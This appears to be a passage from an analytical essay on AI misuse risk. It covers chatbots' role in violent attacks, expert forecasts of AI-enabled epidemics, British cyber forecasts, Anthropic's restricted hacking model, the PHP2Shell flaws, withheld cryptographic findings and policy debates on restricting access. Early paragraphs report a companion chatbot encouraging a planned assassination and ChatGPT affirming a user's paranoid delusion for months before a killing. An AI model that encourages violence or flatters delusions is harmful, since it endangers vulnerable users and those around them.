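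It isn't clear that a chatbot made either attack possible. The Las Vegas attacker was a serving member of the US Army Special Forces, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him only information already public, along with warnings. In the California case, prosecutors charged another man with supplying the bomber with large amounts of chemicals. A chatbot may have saved both attackers some time they would have spent using a search engine. Saving time can matter, since Righetti estimated that many would-be attackers give up when the work takes longer. But both of these men carried out their attacks, so their cases don't show how many others would have quit without the help.

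Ordinary use of chatbots explains much of the pattern. In a 2025 Pew survey, 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30. Even if chatbots had no influence on violence, more than half of attackers in their twenties would probably have used one, and investigators would find some alarming questions in their chat histories, as they used to find alarming searches. The number of such cases will therefore keep rising as more people use AI, however AI affects the number of attacks. A better test would compare the frequency, deadliness and failure rate of attacks before and after chatbots became common, but these attacks are so rare that even a sizable change could take years to detect.

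A chatbot can also affect a person's willingness to attack. On Christmas Day 2021 a 19-year-old man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages on the companion app Replika with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and it encouraged him when he told it about his plan. He was also mentally ill and had fantasized about violence before he downloaded the app. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had agreed for months with his delusion that people were conspiring against him. He hadn't asked it to help him hurt her, so this is closer to a malfunction than to misuse. Both cases are reasons to doubt models that treat the number of people willing to attack as fixed, though neither shows that the man would have been harmless without a chatbot.

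Conversations with a chatbot can also reveal a potential attacker. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a user in British Columbia because of messages about gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the messages didn't show an imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people, most of them children, in Tumbler Ridge. The messages had given OpenAI a warning eight months earlier, which a library or a search engine probably would not have received. Nobody can say whether the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had told them, and companies that reported every violent fantasy would overwhelm the police with false alarms.

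## Forecasts and expert surveys

Police can count fake nudes and regulators can count break-ins, but there are no known epidemics that someone started with AI's help, so estimates of that risk depend on people's judgment. Older history doesn't narrow the estimates much. Suppose no human-caused epidemic killed more than 100,000 people in the last 80 years, although some scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic or COVID-19 was human-caused. If the chance of such an epidemic had been 0.3% every year, the probability of 80 years without one would have been 79%. At 1.5% a year, it would still have been 30%. The record is consistent with both rates, and almost none of those years had capable AI.

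### How researchers collect judgments

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that nobody can calculate risk directly from an AI model's test scores, because the path from a high score to a disaster is too complicated. It recommends asking experts about each stage of that path, as the nuclear power industry does. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. In a Delphi study, the experts then see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

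Researchers usually report the median, or middle answer, because a few extreme answers can't move it much, but it can still mislead. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. A researcher then asks what the chance would be if AI gained some new ability. The first expert raises the estimate to 1.5%, and the other two don't change theirs. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although two of the three experts think the ability makes no difference. The mean rises only from 0.8% to about 1.3%.

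A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In an example from a different subject, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from AI and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Anyone calculating expected harm needs to include the high answers too, since a minority may be right.

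Because experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers use language models to simulate them. The simulated answers can understate how much experts disagree. On the existential risk question, AI models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did. Murray and colleagues found that human experts gave more extreme estimates of cybercrime risk when they had to imagine AI more capable than any they had seen, while simulated experts showed no clear pattern. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls checking such estimates against reality a key unresolved challenge. Groups of human experts also disagree with each other, so their answers are an uncertain standard for judging simulated ones.

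How the question is asked also affects the estimates. In one survey of the public about extinction from AI, people who didn't answer in percentages gave estimates about a million times lower than those who did. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but tiny probabilities are unfamiliar to nearly everyone.

### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

The most detailed survey on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and covered 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both fields.

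In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how 13 possible AI abilities would change it. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

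Another scenario supposes that AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In this scenario, the experts' median forecast was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test, which is odd because making the virus is much closer to causing an epidemic. With only 46 experts, such a small difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely much on the exact numbers.

Respondents' median forecast for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their models hard to trick into giving dangerous help and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By that estimate, these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. As the survey described them, the safeguards also included keeping the leading models' weights private. Open-weight models now trail the leading ones by only a few months in hacking, so the 0.4% may apply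 to a safer world than the present one.

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, objects that only 46 of about 1,500 invited experts completed the survey. The organizers had told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. People who already worry about AI and biology were probably more willing to spend that long, which would push the estimates up. The superforecasters gave similar answers, which is some reassurance because the institute chose them for their results in geopolitical tournaments. The post favors a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited experts took part. Those experts were considerably worried about engineered pathogens but slightly more worried about natural ones. The response rate was much higher, but 13 people are too few to settle the question.

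### Abilities that arrived early

Most respondents expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second threshold, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. There is no comparable evidence that AI enables large numbers of novices to make influenza. Even with the AI models of mid-2025, few novices in the Active Site trial completed all three core tasks, which were easier than making influenza.

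Taken literally, the survey implies that the experts' estimate should now be about 1.5%. But the institute ran a second survey after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the virology test, and the median was 0.3% again. The second survey even used a slightly broader definition, which included epidemics that did $1 trillion in damage. It had different respondents, some of whom may not have known about o3's score.

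Another explanation is that someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s will probably imagine an AI that is better at everything else too. If a narrower model passes the test early, the original estimate no longer fits. This is a general problem with conditional forecasts, which say how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because only one version of the world happens.

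### Predicting the Active Site trial

For the second survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result. The table shows the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
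|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions came closest, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists. Virologists may have done worst because people who have done something for years forget how hard it is to learn. But they were closer than superforecasters on the effect of AI. Virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third and superforecasters expected it to double the rate, while the trial found no clear effect. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between groups could be due to chance, and the trial had only nine successes.

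The respondents also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of answers became much narrower.

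*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, where argument alone had been much less persuasive. The tournament ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but superforecasters and biorisk experts still differed about a hundredfold in their forecasts on engineered pathogens. A real experiment may persuade people better than debate. However, respondents in the newer survey also saw each other's predictions, which can bring forecasts closer together whether or not the group is right.

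After seeing the result, respondents expected a repeat of the trial to find a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low, given how much newer models' advice has improved. Respondents had just overestimated the success rate and may have overcorrected, especially since the trial's result consisted of only four successes.

### Why a fivefold uplift might only double the risk

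Parry and colleagues also asked about imaginary results from a future trial. If 5% of novices succeeded with AI, the median risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift went with roughly a doubling of risk. At 50% success, the median was 1.3%. A simple formula comes close to all three numbers:

yearly risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × novices' success rate

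Respondents didn't state this formula, and three medians are weak evidence for it, but it shows how the two quantities can change by different proportions. The 0.2% is the risk that would remain even if no novice could do the work, because the institute's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and governments and trained specialists could also cause one. Multiplying the novices' success rate by five multiplies only the rest of the risk by five.

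Even the risk from novices may not rise in proportion to their skill, because the people who gain the ability may be less inclined to use it, as in Righetti's model. He calculates that his scenario of AI coaching would still add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his report gave similar medians. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Righetti used data from a forecasting survey to build the model and also helped write the institute's 2025 study.

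Risk can also rise faster than uplift, because a model that enables a quarter of novices to complete the laboratory tasks would probably help them plan and find materials too.

### The British assessment to 2028

Official forecasts of cyberattacks use words with fixed meanings. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses the threat to 2028, and the agency has published other predictions for the same period. An NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 explains that its analysts use a standard scale, on which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. The main predictions look like this on that scale:

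| The NCSC's words | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Somebody uses AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks |
| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI changes what attackers want |

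Martin reported the ransomware prediction on November 3, along with a warning that China and Russia will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028. The prediction about old technology comes from a June speech by the NCSC's chief, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* covers. In the last row, "unlikely" still leaves nearly a one in three chance. Some news reports dropped the probabilities. ABC News changed "highly likely" to "will" in its headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

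These predictions are mostly about whether something will happen, not how much. The first would be true whether there was one ransomware attack on a power company or 200. The NCSC also predicted in 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. That was probably right, but the NCSC didn't estimate the size of the increase, so we can't check whether it expected too little.

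The prediction about old technology already looks cautious. Martin reported that by late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, most of them using familiar weaknesses. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

### The forecasters' record

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What those leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

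The forecasting errors varied in size. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts could also be too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

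Forecasters can be wrong about AI's abilities without being equally wrong about harm. In biology, they expected AI to match top virologists on written tests at least five years later than it did, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. The first mistake would lower an estimate of the danger and the second would raise it, so someone who made both could have reached a reasonable estimate by luck.

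Hacking has fewer steps between ability and harm, because an AI agent can do most of the work itself. Forecasts that underestimate hacking ability are therefore more likely to underestimate attacks too. Attacks rose in autumn 2026, only months after test results jumped that spring. Damage might still rise less than attacks, because better models also help defenders find flaws. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can change them, though Martin reports that it also warns this "is not a given".

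Nobody will soon know whose epidemic forecasts were right. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, that will barely help distinguish a forecast of 0.3%, which gave that outcome a probability of 99.7%, from a forecast of 1.5%, which gave it 98.5%. Researchers can instead check whether people who do well on questions with known answers give different estimates. The 15 respondents who best predicted the Active Site trial gave a median risk of 0.18% before learning the main result and 0.10% afterwards. These estimates were somewhat lower than the whole group's, but the difference is small given how widely answers ranged.

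A forecast that gets the date wrong can do damage even if its estimate of the risk is right. A government that believed the experts in February 2025 would have expected to have at least five years to prepare for AI that could match top virologists on their own test, when it actually had about two months.

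## What limiting access and preparing defenders achieved

Two months is little time to prepare for a dangerous new ability. Companies and governments can try to gain more time by sharing a model or a discovery with only a few people while defenders get ready. They tried this several times in 2026, with an AI model that was unusually good at hacking, flaws in the software behind most websites, and weaknesses in cryptography. Each attempt tested the policy in practice, but without a control group.

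### A hacking model for defenders only

On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. About 50 joined at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. The announcement was also good publicity for Anthropic, but at least one independent developer agreed that the industry needed the time (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

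Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteers. Its counts of serious flaws in those programs show where the work slowed down:

| Stage reached by May 22 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
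| The model reported it | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed it as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

(The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked for the raw reports.)

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That is far below the threshold in the 100-flaw model, where better tools can help defenders only if they patch more than half. But the 14% figure is early, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. A patch took two weeks on average, and maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. Even so, several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

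Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That total covers flaws of any severity, so it can't be compared directly with the 75. It still suggests that having staff to write and install patches mattered at least as much as having the best model.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Either the safeguards were nearly finished on June 2 or Anthropic settled for less than it had described. Anthropic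 also expected many rivals to catch up within six to 12 months, but Moonshot matched Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro after four or five months.

None of this shows how many attacks the restriction prevented. Partners might have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had searched as hard. The closest comparison is from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Mozilla may have put in more effort the second time. The AI-assisted attacks that increased in the autumn mostly used exposed passwords and other old weaknesses, which fixing Firefox's code doesn't address.

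Anthropic could have learned more by randomly choosing which of the 200 organizations got the model in April and which in June, then comparing break-ins between the two groups. It chose by importance instead, which was probably the better way to protect people. With so few organizations, a random comparison would have revealed only a very large difference.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on someone else's server.

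A developer noticed the first signs of one of the PHP vulnerabilities in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair would have broken something else, so the work stopped and started for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) blames the delays on slow decisions and a lack of staff. The foundation arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the problem became urgent only on August 11, when the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day.

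The developers had suspected a problem for two years, and made it their top priority once somebody proved that an attacker could use it. Exploits usually help attackers more than defenders, but this one gave the defenders proof they had been missing.

The developers then had to write a patch and get it to the largest web hosts without alerting attackers. They kept the work secret for about ten weeks. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the secret came out just before the planned release. Rumors spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. According to the foundation, the company Chainguard then published software containing the patch before other users could get it, which let attackers study the fix. The developers released the patches a day early, on October 21.

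Giving more defenders a head start makes a leak like this more likely. If each organization has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 organizations and 87% with 200.

Some attackers started before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. These attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Independent discovery is plausible, since two groups of defenders reported the same cause on the same day.

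Reports through October 28 show that PHP2Shell had real victims, but few for a flaw in software that most websites use. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit it, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. As of October 26, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one researcher's decoy servers had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but he had set them up to make the attack easy, and nobody had reported mass exploitation. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a break-in at a network linked to the US government.

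Giving the big web hosts PHP patches early probably helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives the coordination much of the credit but also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Owners took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and Japanese banks did the same. All of this happened in the same week, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

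The danger also continued after October. Greig cites an estimate by the security company Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Another firm, Trail of Bits, says it has kept private an attack that works reliably on ordinary servers. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the developers patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, including one that an October repair had not fully fixed.

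### Weaknesses that nobody will describe

AI companies have published some of their discoveries in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. Each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by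 mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

Secrecy hinders defenders less than usual in this case, because an organization can replace its old cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it, while a programmer has to know what a flaw is to patch it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had argued in July that this was an ideal time for AI to get good at finding cryptographic weaknesses, since the world was already switching to new algorithms.

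The secrecy is only partial, however, because rivals now know that there is something to find and that AI can find it. Organizations outside the small group that knows the details can't judge how quickly they need to act. On December 2, one US government notice called the discoveries a significant threat, while another found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials have mixed interests. The National Security Agency protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and attack software stolen from the agency made WannaCry possible.

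*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She argues that people can trust a cipher only because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. She also thinks mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown would hold back honest researchers but not hostile ones. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies, which also want to keep working, cite her in their statement.

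Her argument is strong if hostile researchers work independently, and weaker if they depend on stealing or copying the leading companies' work, because a slowdown would then delay them too. But a delay would help only if organizations used it to replace their old cryptography, and many had been in no hurry to do so. The discovery gave them a reason to start, much as Calif's exploit did for PHP.

### Three views of what to do with the time

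Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile governments. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and companies to protect model weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite being enemies, because neither wanted terrorists or more countries to have them. The case is most persuasive for biology, where one successful attack might kill millions before anyone could make a vaccine.

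Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a government trying to contain that ability would have to watch more and more people, and eventually anyone with an ordinary computer. She would treat the delay before an ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society can prepare for its certain spread.

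Where repairs are possible, her proposal depends on defenders starting them before attackers get the new capability, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new hacking ability causes 100 extra break-ins a month until defenders finish 12 months of repairs. If everyone gets it at once, there are 1,200 extra break-ins. If a restriction delays attackers by seven months and defenders work throughout, there are only 500. If defenders start their repairs only when attackers get the ability, there are still 1,200, but seven months later. If no repair exists, the delay prevents 700 break-ins even if nobody prepares, because attackers would otherwise have caused 100 in each of those months. Nonproliferation is therefore more useful against engineered plagues than against break-ins.

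Companies have begun to talk in Toner's terms. In August 2026, more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of "a limited window" to strengthen defenses, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The following week, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

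In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put resilience first. They define it as society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and call it the most neglected defense. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will determine how soon it changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that nonproliferation can make society more fragile, because everyone then depends on the few companies that have powerful models, and a single leak or failure can do great damage.

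The PHP case supports Kapoor and his coauthors on one point. PHP's developers had two years' warning and a scan by one of the best models, but they lacked people and a way to make decisions. Resilience takes years and money to build, though, and without a restriction attackers get the new tools in the meantime. The three views therefore overlap more than their titles imply. Toner's buffer requires someone to hold the ability back for a while, and it is useful only if someone uses that time to do the work that Kapoor and his coauthors want.

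The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) takes a position close to Toner's. It concludes that controlled access, export controls on chips and limits on distributing models may gain time but are unlikely to last, because the technology spreads quickly around the world. Its experts expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, and perhaps defenders later if investment continues.

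### Deciding whether to release a model's weights

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer needs a careful estimate of the risk beforehand. The marginal-risk framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 has six steps. The last column applies it to an open-weight model about as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for the hacking model |
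|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would attack whom, and how? | Criminals with little skill break into small companies |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without the model? | A good deal, using free attack tools, older open models and resold access to closed ones |
| 3. Existing defenses | What stops it now? | Patches, strong passwords and the police |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What does the model add? | Cheap, complete attacks on practice networks, without refusals; nobody has measured the extra crime |
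| 5. Ease of defense | How well can defenders adapt? | Well where updates install themselves, badly on neglected systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Mainly whether small companies get better tools than their attackers have |

The second and third steps prevent the common mistake of judging a model's risk by its output alone. In a 2024 example, a language model could write convincing fraudulent emails. Criminals could already write such emails, and spam filters and browsers block many attacks however good the writing is, so counting all the resulting fraud as new would overstate the risk the model added. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research at the time was too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

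The fourth step is the hardest because marginal risk depends on what criminals will do with a model that they wouldn't have done without it. Marginal risk also changes over time. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for automated flaw-finding in 2024 assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers, which was true of Glasswing's partners in the summer of 2026 but much less true of small companies outside the program.

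### What restriction costs

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 partners would be one in a thousand. The program protected more people than that ratio implies, because everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla repairs it. But a company with its own unusual software didn't get this help, nor did a hospital whose equipment no partner makes.

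A release with safeguards reaches many more people but blocks some lawful work. People use the same methods to find flaws in their own networks as in other people's, and a scientist studying how a virus spreads asks some of the same questions as someone who wants to spread it. Suppose 100,000 researchers ask a model about dangerous pathogens and ten of them mean harm. A filter that stops all ten and wrongly stops only 2% of the others will block about 2,000 honest researchers, or 200 for every dangerous one. That may be justified if the filter prevents a plague, but it probably isn't if the answers are in any library.

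Checking who the users are could reduce this drawback. Anthropic has a program that lets verified security professionals work without some of the safeguards. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes problems with verification. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. It found the users' intentions hard to determine, and said that researchers linked to hostile governments "routinely evade our access controls". Verification may therefore turn away honest scientists who lack a well-known employer and still let a government's laboratory through.

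Restriction also gives much power to whoever decides on access. Anthropic chose which companies would learn about their flaws first, and some of those it left out compete with the ones it let in. The company may have chosen well, but nobody outside it had a say. Governments can cut off access too. Anthropic reported that the US government had used export controls to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders who rely on a restricted model can therefore lose it overnight, while criminals keep any model they have already downloaded.

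### Screening DNA orders

Some restrictions apply to materials instead of models. A person planning to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which most laboratories order from specialized companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also places little burden on lawful users, because few of them order anything dangerous.

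Screening DNA orders works well only if nearly every supplier does it. If 90% of suppliers screen properly, someone who tries one at random has a 10% chance of reaching a careless one, but someone who tries five has a 41% chance. Suppliers could make repeated attempts riskier by reporting refused orders to each other and to the police. Sri Lanka's pesticide bans reached every supplier at once, and DNA screening needs to do the same across many countries. Nearly every company filled the order for 1918 influenza sequences, which shows how far the industry has been from that.

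Bettelheim and Owens also report that scientists warn that AI can design sequences screening software doesn't recognize, so suppliers will have to keep improving the software. Screening would still stop people who can't design such sequences or don't know that they need to, and it doesn't require anyone to keep an AI model secret.
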